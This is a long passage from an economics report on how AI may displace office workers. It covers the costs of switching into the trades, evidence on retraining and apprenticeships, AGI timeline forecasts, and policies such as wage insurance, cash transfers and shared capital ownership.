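Few people rewire their house because electricians charge slightly less, so the lower values of σ seem more realistic. At those values, electricians' pay would no longer cover the $60,000 budget. Office workers who lose their income may also put off repairs and renovations, which would lower electricians' pay further.

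Pay would fall much less if people spread out across occupations. Construction and extraction employed 6.4 million people in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), so 75,000 newcomers would add only about 1%. If all 752,100 took these jobs, the workforce would grow by about 12%, and pay would fall by 7% if σ were 1.5 and by 20% if it were 0.5.

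The number of electricians can't grow quickly. Apprentices need an employer or a union to take them on, and most states require a licence at the end. A rush of applicants would first lengthen waiting lists. These limits protect the pay of qualified electricians, but they also mean that the trade can't absorb many of the people who lose office jobs.

### Injuries, age and building slumps

Physical jobs are also more dangerous than office work. Electricians risk shocks, burns and falls, and may have to lift components weighing 50 pounds. Truck drivers have one of the highest death rates of any occupation. Practical nurses have one of the highest rates of injury and illness, from lifting patients, needle accidents and infections. Aides risk back injuries and sometimes face violent behaviour from clients.

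Years of kneeling and lifting also wear people out. An office worker who starts an electrician's apprenticeship at 45 won't earn full pay until about 50, and may then have only ten years of heavy work left. Some older tradespeople start their own business or become supervisors, but a crew needs only one supervisor.

Demand for building work rises and falls sharply. American construction lost about three in ten of its jobs between 2006 and early 2011, after the housing boom ended. The family with the $60,000 budget would lose $15,000 in three months without work. At $400 a month, it would need more than three years to save that much, and some of those savings are meant for retirement. Unemployment benefits would cover part of the loss. Plumbers who do emergency repairs have steadier work than those on building sites, and practical nurses probably have the steadiest of all, since people need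 care in recessions too.

### Who is shut out

Women hold most clerical and care jobs, so the office jobs most likely to disappear are largely held by women. They hold only a few per cent of electricians' and plumbers' jobs, which people often recommend as an alternative. Strength explains only part of why so few women work in these trades, since women do a lot of heavy lifting in nursing homes. Apprentices often find places through family and friends, some women face harassment on building sites, and early starts are difficult for anyone who has to take children to school.

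A clerk earning $46,120 a year who became a home care aide would lose about $10,300 a year. One who spent a year training as a practical nurse would eventually gain about $18,300 a year. For many displaced clerks, that is the most promising of these moves, but practical nursing will probably add few jobs. The Bureau expects about 51,800 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave. It expects the occupation to add only 19,700 jobs over the decade, and office support to lose 38 times as many.

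Health and legal rules exclude others. Electricians need good colour vision to tell wires apart. Federal rules bar some people with epilepsy, high blood pressure or other medical conditions from driving heavy trucks. Drivers must also pass vision and hearing tests and take random drug tests, and they can lose their licence for drink-driving. Long-haul drivers may also be away for weeks, which rules out the job for many single parents.

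### Students are moving away from computing

Undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate enrolment fell by 18% and graduate enrolment by 27%.

In spring 2025, enrolment at community colleges that focus on vocational courses was about 12% higher than a year earlier and nearly 20% higher than in 2020, according to the Clearinghouse. Few of the new students are likely to be former programmers. Overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly in 2026, so most people who avoided computing probably chose another subject at college.

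Students who choose a field because it is hiring now may arrive too late, because training takes years. Computing enrolment boomed when programmers were scarce, and many of those students graduated just as firms stopped hiring beginners. The same could happen to apprentices who start now and qualify around 2031, if the data centres are finished by then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects computing and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3% by 2035, about twice as fast as employment overall. If that is right, students may be leaving computing too quickly, but the Bureau is cautious about new technology, so it could be underestimating how much programming AI will do.

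## Can retraining and apprenticeships move people into good jobs?

Retraining and apprenticeships can move some people into good jobs. The best American training programmes for workers without degrees raised earnings by 12% to 34%, and the gains lasted for years. But the programmes were small, they screened their applicants, and they mostly moved people from very low pay to somewhat better pay. Apprenticeships in the skilled trades lead to higher wages, but fewer than half of American apprentices finish.

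### What losing a job costs

People who lose a steady job usually earn less for many years, even after they find another. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records to follow American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, the men lost an average of 1.4 years' worth of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. These totals discount later losses by 5% a year.

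For someone earning $46,120, the median for a material recording clerk, the loss would be about $65,000 in good times and $129,000 in bad times. However, the estimates cover men under 50 who had been in their job for at least three years, according to NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*. Most clerks are women, whose losses could be different.

Earnings losses after job loss also vary widely from worker to worker. Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, studied Swedish workers whose workplaces closed. Losses varied as much among people of similar age and schooling as they did between such groups, and they were largest for people who were already vulnerable. Still, in an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded that the best simple way to identify those who would lose most was to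 look for older workers in routine jobs.

Many displaced workers lose pay because their occupation has changed since they entered it. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to measure how quickly each occupation's skill requirements were changing. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lack the skills now required for new jobs in their old occupation move to lower-paid occupations where their existing skills are still useful.

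German records show a similar pattern. Ivanov (2024) compared workers who lost their jobs in plant closures and found that losses were up to 90% larger for those whose occupation had changed most since they entered it. These workers were also out of work longer and changed occupations more often.

If missing skills cause much of the loss, training should be able to reduce it. Braxton draws this conclusion in the Stone Centre interview *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, but neither study tested training.

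### Training for one industry

The most encouraging evidence comes from programmes that train people for particular jobs in one industry, usually with advice from local employers. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomised trials with 6,465 participants in total. Most participants were Black or Hispanic, had low incomes and lacked a degree. Each trial used a lottery to choose among suitable applicants, so later differences in earnings should come from the programme.

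The table shows the three trials that followed people for at least five years. The gains are averages for everyone offered a place, including those who dropped out.

| Programme | Training | Earnings gain in year two | Latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, in New York, Oklahoma and Ohio | Usually a few weeks to several months, for jobs in IT, health care, manufacturing, transport or environmental clean-up | 14% | 12%, after about six years |
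| Project QUEST, in San Antonio | One to three years at a community college, mainly for health care jobs such as nursing | Slightly negative, as most people were still studying | 15%, in year 11 |
| Year Up, in several cities | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, mainly in IT, business and finance | About 39% | 34%, in year five |

The fourth trial covered three older programmes and found a 29% gain in the second year, but did not follow people for longer.

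Besides technical skills, the programmes taught people how to behave at interviews and at work. Staff also helped them find jobs, vouched for them to employers, and kept in touch afterwards to sort out problems. Two of the WorkAdvance providers at first tried placing about half of their participants straight into jobs without training, but they thought the results were poor and largely stopped doing this. People who joined later, when nearly everyone trained first, seem to have gained more, though the difference could be due to chance.

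The earnings gains came mainly from better-paid jobs, since the effects on employment were small or faded, so the choice of industry mattered a great deal. Per Scholas, the WorkAdvance provider that trained people for IT, raised earnings by 26% in the second year. St. Nick's Alliance also got more people into its target industry, pest control and environmental clean-up, but those jobs paid no better than their other options, and their earnings hardly changed. At a provider in Ohio, the most common job among trainees who entered the target industries was personal care aide, one of the worst-paid jobs in the country.

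Even the large gains started from a low base. Year Up raised the share of people earning at least $15 an hour from 15% to 46%, but only about 15% earned more than $20, which is $41,600 a year for full-time work. Wages have risen since the trial in the mid-2010s, but most participants were still far from being able to support a family alone.

The programmes were still good value. Per Scholas cost about $4,500 more per person than the services people would otherwise have used, and raised each person's earnings by a total of $28,700 over five years. Year Up cost about $23,100 more per person and produced about $38,500 in benefits over the same period.

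### General government training

Broader government programmes have done less well in trials. Katz and colleagues report that Job Corps, YouthBuild and a New York internship scheme, all for disadvantaged young people, raised earnings by less than 10% after three or four years. The main federal programmes for low-income adults and laid-off workers produced smaller gains than the best industry programmes. In the largest recent trial of those federal programmes, offering people funding for training as well as help from staff had not detectably raised their earnings after 30 months.

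One likely reason is that general programmes often let people train for jobs that pay little or have few openings. These programmes also tend to do less to persuade employers to hire the trainees.

Training people for one industry doesn't always raise their earnings, however. Three more recent trials of health care programmes, with courses of six to eight months, found no detectable gain in earnings after three years. People who missed out on a place got almost as much training elsewhere, and the programmes seem to have prepared people for lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did.

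### Who gets through the screening

The industry programmes turned away applicants who seemed unlikely to finish or to get hired. WorkAdvance providers required applicants to read and do maths at a level between sixth and tenth grade, roughly what schools expect of children aged 11 to 16. Some also required a drug test, and Per Scholas required a high school diploma or its equivalent. Applicants also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which tended to weed out less motivated people.

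Someone who hated school, did badly there, or left college after a year could still meet these requirements and do well if they can read a manual and work out percentages. Project QUEST also gave people with weak reading or maths extra time to catch up. But people who could not pass the screening were never in the trials, so the results don't apply to them.

Screening may also be part of why the training works. Employers who have had bad experiences with job schemes may trust a programme they know is selective. If the programme admitted everyone, more trainees might struggle, and employers might stop taking its recommendations. Katz and colleagues suggest that people who can't yet pass the screening could first go through a youth programme such as YouthBuild, but that would take longer and cost more.

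### Why small programmes may not scale

A programme with a few hundred trainees can rely on a handful of experienced staff who know the local employers, but a national version would need thousands of them. It would also have to train people for jobs with enough vacancies. A city that can absorb 200 new IT technicians a year may not have jobs for 5,000.

The trials also can't detect harm to people outside them. If a trainee gets a job that would otherwise have gone to another applicant, the trial counts the trainee's gain but not the other person's loss. Katz and colleagues cite a large French experiment on job-search help, which found that such losses were substantial where unemployment was high. They think the problem is smaller for industry programmes, which aim at jobs that employers struggle to fill. That is reasonable when the labour market is strong, but less so if AI reduces hiring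 in many occupations at once.

AI also raises doubts about the fields in which these programmes have worked best. About a decade ago, Per Scholas and Year Up did well by getting people into junior jobs in IT, business and finance. Employers have since cut back on beginners in some of these fields. Training for nursing looks safer, but it takes longer and places are limited.

### Retraining people from AI-exposed jobs

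Trainees from jobs exposed to AI have done fairly well so far, mostly by moving into less exposed work. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied federal training programmes from 2012 to 2023. Many trainees had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks. The researchers matched each trainee with a similar person from a similarly exposed occupation who had received only help with job hunting.

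Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter, or about 14%, than the workers they were matched with in the nine months after the programme. Those who trained for another highly exposed job gained less, about $1,040 per quarter. In a newer version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that the gain for people from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to trainees moving into less exposed occupations.

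These gains are much larger than the trial of federal training suggested. The trial took place in the slower job market of the early 2010s, while the largest gains in Hyman and colleagues' data came when employers were struggling to hire. Their estimate could also be too high, because caseworkers help decide who gets training and may pick people who are keener or more capable in ways the records don't show. The researchers point out that trainees and the workers they were matched with had similar earnings before the training, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

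The study also follows people for only nine months, and about four-fifths of the training records lacked the occupation codes it needed. The exposure scores date from 2017, and for the earlier years they mostly measure how easily ordinary software could do a job. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well retraining works for people competing with AI agents.

Most people in jobs highly exposed to AI are fairly well placed to change occupation, though clerical workers often aren't. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) rated occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 23.9 million were in occupations with above-average ability to adapt. About 3.3 million workers were highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. In another version of the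 paper, they put that group at 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, so the number depends heavily on the method.

### American apprenticeships

An apprentice is an employee who learns on the job and takes classes. In the United States the employer pays the wage, and employers or unions usually pay for most of the training. The federal government contributes little. Its yearly apprenticeship budget is $285 million, according to Work Shift's *One million apprentices two years to go* (2026), or about $400 for each of the country's 714,000 active apprentices.

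The Trump administration wants a million active apprentices, but the number of people starting apprenticeships has been falling. Employers who are unsure about the future hire fewer beginners, including apprentices, so apprenticeships are likely to be scarce just when many people have lost their jobs.

Apprentices in the United States are more likely to quit than to finish. Grimes and Hoecker report in *Reaching One Million Active Apprentices Starts with Retention* that 46.8% of the roughly 167,000 people who started an apprenticeship in 2017 had completed it within six years. A higher share of students, 61%, finish a four-year degree in six years, but apprentices who quit have earned a wage and rarely owe tuition.

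Most apprentices who leave do so in the early months. The national database doesn't record why, but unions and training organisations told Grimes and Hoecker about problems with childcare, transport and money. In the building trades, some also find they can't stand the physical work, the irregular hours or the long drives to sites.

Anyone choosing an apprenticeship should ask what share of those who start it finish. The official completion rate leaves out everyone who quits during probation, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Registered Apprenticeship Program Completion Rates* (2026). If 100 people start, 20 quit during probation and 37 finish, the official rate is 46% (37 out of 80), not 37%.

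AI could make it harder to offer apprenticeships in office work. Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University, says in Kellogg Insight (2026) that apprentices traditionally pay for their training by earning less than they produce for a while. If AI can do the simple tasks that trainees used to do, trainees produce little of value while they learn, and employers have less reason to train them. Apprentice electricians, by contrast, can still do useful work such as carrying, measuring and pulling cable.

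### Germany and Switzerland

Apprenticeships are far more common in Germany than in the United States. Germany has about 1.2 million apprentices, or roughly 26 for every 1,000 workers. The American rate is 4.2 per 1,000, according to JFF's *Reaching the Goal of One Million Apprenticeships* (2026). German apprentices usually train for two to three and a half years, splitting their time between a firm and a vocational school. The firm pays for their wages and their training at work, while the state pays for the school. Apprentices can train for office jobs, such as bank clerk, as well as for manual trades.

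Swiss firms typically recover their costs by the end of an apprenticeship, while German firms don't. In *Costs and Benefits of Apprenticeship Training* (2009), Regina Dionisius and colleagues attribute this partly to Swiss apprentices spending more of their time on productive work. German firms can still benefit later if the apprentice stays, because they save the cost of hiring someone from outside.

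Almost three in ten German apprenticeship contracts end early. Many of these apprentices sign a new contract with another firm or in another trade, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the American dropout rate.

Germany and Switzerland show that employers will train large numbers of young people if schools, employers' associations and unions all support the system. Their experience is less useful for retraining a 45-year-old office worker, because most of their apprentices are in their teens or early twenties.

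### Do specific skills age faster?

Critics of early vocational training worry that it prepares people for today's jobs but leaves them less able to adapt later. The best-known evidence is *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017), by Eric Hanushek, Guido Schwerdt and colleagues, which compared men in 11 countries. Men with vocational education were more likely than men with general education to have a job when young, but less likely to have one later in life. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems, including Germany and Switzerland.

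Outdated skills are one explanation, but manual work also wears people out, which could push older tradesmen out of work even if their skills were still in demand. The study also compared men of different ages at one point in time, so the older men had trained under an older system.

Ivanov's results on German plant closures are more direct evidence that skills become outdated. *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (Ek, 2025) found that in Sweden, the workers most likely to leave declining routine work were generalists, meaning people who had another option nearly as good as their current job.

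A degree doesn't necessarily protect against this. David Deming and Kadeem Noray found that American graduates in subjects such as computing and engineering start out with a large pay advantage but lose more than half of it within a decade, as employers ask for newer skills. An electrician's knowledge of circuits may well stay useful longer than a programmer's knowledge of a particular language. AI also makes it less clear which general skills are safe, since it has become good at writing and analysis.

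### People leaving office work by choice

Some young people are changing career plans before they lose a job. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026), an article from the education news site the Hechinger Report, describes Keon Davis, who studied marketing at the University of Wisconsin. During a summer internship, Davis saw ChatGPT do tasks like his, such as writing outreach emails and researching customers. He joined Teach for America, which places graduates in schools, and is now in his third year teaching eight- and nine-year-olds in New York.

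Others give up more of what they studied. *She went to college to become a social worker* (Hsu, 2026) describes a graduate who moved into the skilled trades. In Marketplace's *AI is pushing young people toward the trades* (2025), another graduate says that more university "wasn't very appealing" after his first degree had not led to a career. As an apprentice, he earns a wage while he trains and has a guaranteed job at the end.

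Davis still uses his degree, because American state schools normally require teachers to have one. A graduate who becomes an electrician mostly starts again, and has to live on an apprentice's pay for years. Suppose a clerk earning $46,120 starts a five-year apprenticeship that pays half of an electrician's $63,190 in the first year and rises by a tenth of that salary each year:

| Year | Apprentice's pay | Compared with clerk's pay | Running total |
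|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31,600 | −$14,500 | −$14,500 |
| 2 | $37,900 | −$8,200 | −$22,700 |
| 3 | $44,200 | −$1,900 | −$24,600 |
| 4 | $50,600 | +$4,400 | −$20,200 |
| 5 | $56,900 | +$10,800 | −$9,400 |
| 6, qualified | $63,190 | +$17,100 | +$7,600 |

The clerk comes out ahead in the sixth year, a good return for a 25-year-old living with parents. A single parent might not be able to cover the $24,600 shortfall in the first three years, and someone who quits in the third year bears most of the cost for little of the benefit. If the clerk's job was going to disappear anyway, the apprenticeship looks much better.

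There is little research on how many people are making such moves because of AI. Yoder reports that the number of registered apprentices aged 24 and under rose by 20% between 2022 and 2024, but demand for construction workers was also growing over that period.

### Credentials as a barrier

People with the skills for a new job may still need a credential to be hired. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 85% of growing jobs in the United States require credentials or certifications. It also projects that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation over the next decade. Of these workers, only about one in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and almost half would face large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credential requirements.

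These modeled figures depend on assumptions about how quickly employers adopt AI. The 85% figure probably overstates how rigid the barriers are, because McKinsey counts credentials that employers prefer but don't require. Employers can waive a preference for a promising applicant, although they have rarely done so even after dropping degree requirements from their job advertisements.

Legal requirements are harder to get around than those set by employers. A medical receptionist can't work as a practical nurse without a licence, even after years of dealing with patients, but a warehouse clerk who wants to repair the conveyor belts usually only has to persuade an employer to provide the training.

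## What could support households if good jobs became scarcer?

Retraining only helps if there are good jobs to train for. If good jobs became scarcer, some households would need help moving between jobs, and others would need income that doesn't come from work. There is good evidence that wage insurance, which tops up the pay of laid-off people who take a lower-paid job, helps the first group. Cash payments or shares in companies could support the second, but replacing their full wages this way would be enormously expensive unless AI first made the economy much richer. Most of the evidence on these policies comes from the United States.

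### Two futures

Autor and Thompson describe two ways AI could change the value of human work. In the first, AI keeps changing which skills employers need, and new kinds of work appear that nobody can picture yet, as has happened before. About 60% of American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new work usually doesn't go to the people who lost the old work, and it may not appear fast enough to make up for the losses.

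In the second future, machines do everything better and more cheaply than people. Labour would no longer be scarce, so most people would have nothing to sell, although beachfront land and social status would still be scarce. Workers in rich countries now receive about 60% of the value their economies produce. Autor and Thompson worry about who would own the machines and about people losing the sense of purpose they get from work. They also fear for democracy, because American politicians already treat adults without jobs as less deserving than workers.

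They are "highly confident" that most adults will still have fairly familiar jobs in 2030, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. They also think a crisis could come long before machines can do everything, if workers' share of national income fell sharply within a decade or two.

### Pay when computers can do all the essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models pay in something like the second future. Restrepo assumes that AI developers learn how to do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, which is the paper's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the supply of computing power keeps growing.

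Restrepo classes work as "bottleneck" work if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, such as producing food and energy. All other work is "supplementary", which might include hospitality, crafts and academic economics.

Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If people alone did one of these essential jobs, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it was worth using computers instead. People may keep some supplementary work, because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

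If an AI system can do an hour of an accountant's work with $30 of computing power, no employer will pay an accountant more than $30 for that hour. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because computing power has other uses and so always has a price.

In the simplest version, where all work is essential, the economy's output is:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the supply of computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit. Total wages are A × H, so labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). Suppose A is 1 and H is 60:

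| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 400 | 460 | 60 | 13% |
| 4,000 | 4,060 | 60 | 1.5% |

Wages stay the same while the economy grows about 40-fold, and nearly all of the extra income goes to the owners of computers.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much in total. Some workers could still earn much less. If progress depends on a slowly growing supply of computing power, wages adjust gradually. If it depends on sudden improvements in AI, a group's pay can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only they could do.

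Even the claim about workers as a group is doubtful. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from machines that need people to run them, and could lose that benefit. A zone without AI would also have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be and machines reach it. Wages could fall even earlier if automation spreads faster than businesses can invest. If there is always harder work for people to do, wages could rise forever.

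Labour's share of national income falls to zero only if computers can do every essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if computers can't do some essential physical work, and that work always accounts for a fifth of spending, workers keep a fifth of national income however much computing power there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check what AI produces, and that this will limit growth. That would keep good checkers valuable, but it might not help people who can't tell whether the AI is right.

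The process could also take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If AI needed a brain's worth of computing power to replace each person, the supply would have to grow many thousandfold to replace the whole workforce. But AI probably needs far less for many office tasks.

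### Would people still pay for human contact?

Even if machines could make everything, people might still want to buy some things from other people. Imas, an economist now at Google DeepMind, calls this kind of work the "relational sector" in *What will be scarce?* and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts. The argument starts from farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today. As food became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and workers moved into making those. If AI makes most products cheap, spending and jobs could shift towards services whose value depends on a person providing them.

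Rich households already spend this way. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also ran experiments in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but raised the value of an AI-generated print by only 21%.

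The philosopher and economist Philip Trammell replied that people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors keep coming up with other things to buy. Imas answered that performers are a tiny part of the relational sector, which already employs nearly 50 million Americans. That is a good reply about jobs, but Imas accepts that labour's share of income may still fall, and thinks the outlook is worse for poor countries that make goods for rich ones.

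But relational work can pay badly even when demand for it is growing, as home care does. It also depends on customers having money to spend. If only the richest tenth of American adults had any, each would have to employ about six people full time to keep today's workforce busy. So the relational sector could provide many decent jobs if income were widely spread, but it can't spread income widely by itself.

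Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, thinks Imas may be right about the economy but dislikes the society that economy would create. Collier looks at three groups whose standing did not depend on work: courtiers at Versailles, upper-class women in an American city in the 1980s, and working-class Italian Americans in 1950s Boston, who had jobs but cared little about them. All three groups shut out outsiders, gossiped constantly and punished anyone who behaved differently. Collier argues that ordinary jobs let people earn respect for what they do instead of whom they know.

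These are three hand-picked cases, and two of the groups were hereditary elites with privileges to defend. A nurse or a teacher also earns respect for skill, so a country with many relational jobs would not necessarily resemble Versailles. Collier's argument applies better to a world where people have no jobs or need personal connections to get one.

### Forecasts from 2028 to 2116

Experts disagree by decades about when AI could do most human work, partly because they are forecasting different things. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers only programming. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers all office work and includes forecasts from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews other forecasts,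 including a large survey of experts.

| Source | What AI can do | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid-2028 |
| Prediction markets and computing trends, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | AGI, variously defined | 2030s |
| Experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens this century |
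| Superforecasters, in Forecasting Research Institute | Same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Large expert survey, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The experts who gave 2050 put the chance of it happening this century at 80%. Together, their answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

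The 2047 and 2116 dates come from the same survey. The review attributes the gap to the time businesses need to adopt AI, but 69 years is a long time for that, so the wording of the questions probably matters too. A year earlier, the survey's date for full automation was 2164, so these distant forecasts can shift by decades within a year.

Short-term forecasts have also been too cautious. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected that by the end of the year, the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. By 8 May, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

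Economists expect little disruption even from very capable AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 but expected most economic trends to continue. The rapid scenario includes AI that can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots that do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

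According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts thought this scenario would cut the share of adults working or looking for work from about 62% now to 55% by 2050, with about 10 million fewer jobs. They also expected the richest tenth to own 80% of wealth. HCAMag, a human resources magazine, reports that the economists' forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force ranged from 45.5% to 61%.

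The disagreement was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive. Households therefore can't plan around a date, and supports that help whether or not good jobs become scarcer are worth more than those that help in only one case.

### Who would receive money and who would pay?

| Support | Who receives it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Laid-off people who take a lower-paid job | Taxpayers, or employers through unemployment insurance |
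| Unconditional cash | Everyone, or everyone below an income limit | Taxpayers |
| Shared ownership of capital | Everyone who gets a stake, often from birth | Taxpayers, or companies that have to give up shares |
| Union agreements and wage floors | People in work | Employers, their customers, and governments that buy services such as care |

In the survey of economic forecasts, experts strongly preferred targeted help such as retraining. The general public supported targeted help but also liked the idea of a guaranteed job or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

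### Wage insurance

The best evidence on wage insurance comes from an American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The government paid those aged 50 or older who took a lower-paying job half the difference in wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. A laid-off clerk who had earned $46,120 and became a home care aide on $35,800 would get $5,160 in the first year, bringing their income to $40,960.

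In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people who qualified for the programme with similar people who did not. Autor and Thompson report that those who qualified found work about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. They did not end up in worse jobs. The programme paid for itself, because people claimed less unemployment benefit and paid more tax.

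Few labour policies have results this good. But the programme did not help people return to their old pay any faster, and a national version might work less well because many laid-off people could be competing for the same jobs. Wage insurance also does nothing for people who can't get a first job, because they have no old wage to insure, and it would be useless if human work lost most of its value.

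### Unconditional cash

OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 similar people received $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40 when they joined.

Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported the effects on work in 2024:

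- **Employment:** The share of people working or looking for work fell by about 2 percentage points.
- **Hours:** People worked about 1.3 hours less a week, or roughly eight working days a year. Their partners cut back by a similar amount.
- **Income:** Recipients' income from other sources fell by about $1,500 a year, an eighth of the payment.
- **Job quality:** People did not find better jobs. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, though younger people may have studied a little more.

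In a companion paper, Sarah Miller and colleagues found that stress and food insecurity fell substantially in the first year, but the improvement soon faded. Physical health did not improve.

These results weaken the claim that cash gives people time to find better work. They do less to weaken the case for using cash to replace lost wages, since recipients kept most of the extra money and few stopped working. Some worked fewer hours, but that would matter less if there were too few jobs. But the recipients knew the payments would end, and 1,000 people are too few to affect local rents or wages, so the trial can't show what a permanent payment to everyone would do.

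Cost is the bigger obstacle. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly three-fifths of current federal revenue. Even then, two parents would receive only $24,000 of the $60,000 a year that a family of three needs for a modest life in a cheap city.

### A share in the machines

Autor and Thompson prefer "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in companies and other productive assets from birth. If AI made labour less valuable and capital more so, people would lose as workers but gain as owners. They also think owners are in a stronger political position than people who rely on a benefit the government can cut. They say the stakes would have to be large, carry voting rights and be hard to sell to rich buyers.

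A holding that pays $20,000 a year at a 4% return has to be worth $500,000 ($20,000 ÷ 0.04). At a 3% return it would have to be worth about $667,000, and at 6% about $333,000. Giving every American adult $500,000 would take $135 trillion, around three-quarters of all American household wealth.

Investing the money at birth costs less but takes decades. At a 4% annual return after inflation, about $39,000 invested for a newborn and left untouched would grow to $500,000 by age 65. The US government is putting $1,000 each into "Trump Accounts" for children born between 2025 and 2028. On the same assumptions, each deposit would grow to $12,800 and pay about $510 a year. These accounts would not help a 45-year-old clerk who loses a job in 2030.

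Governments could afford much larger stakes if AI made the economy far richer. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that they would then need to give workers only a small share of the extra output. In the last row of the table based on Restrepo's model, a transfer worth 1.5% of output would double workers' incomes. Restrepo suggests either taxing the gains to fund a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

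Alaska already invests part of its oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend from the fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, though more people worked part time. It has lasted since 1982, which supports the idea that voters defend payments they see as their own property. But politicians have often cut it, and Britain stopped opening child trust funds for newborns in 2011, six years after launching them.

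Which assets people own also matters. Tholen (2026), in *From human capital to asset ownership*, argues that competition between AI models will make AI a cheap substitute for graduates, while most of the profit goes to the few firms that control the cloud platforms, chips and leading models. If so, a fund that owned mainly businesses using AI might gain little. Nobody yet knows which firms will keep the profits, so a broadly diversified fund would be safer.

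### Union agreements and wage floors

Unions and minimum wages change how employers divide income before taxes. Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues (2019) studied 138 increases in American state minimum wages. Pay rose, and the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the next five years. They found some signs of job losses in industries that compete with other places, such as manufacturing. Office work that people can do from anywhere might be similarly vulnerable.

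Unions can also bargain over AI. In 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that stops studios from making them use it. The writers could shut down production, but a clerk whom software can replace has little leverage over an employer, and only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union.

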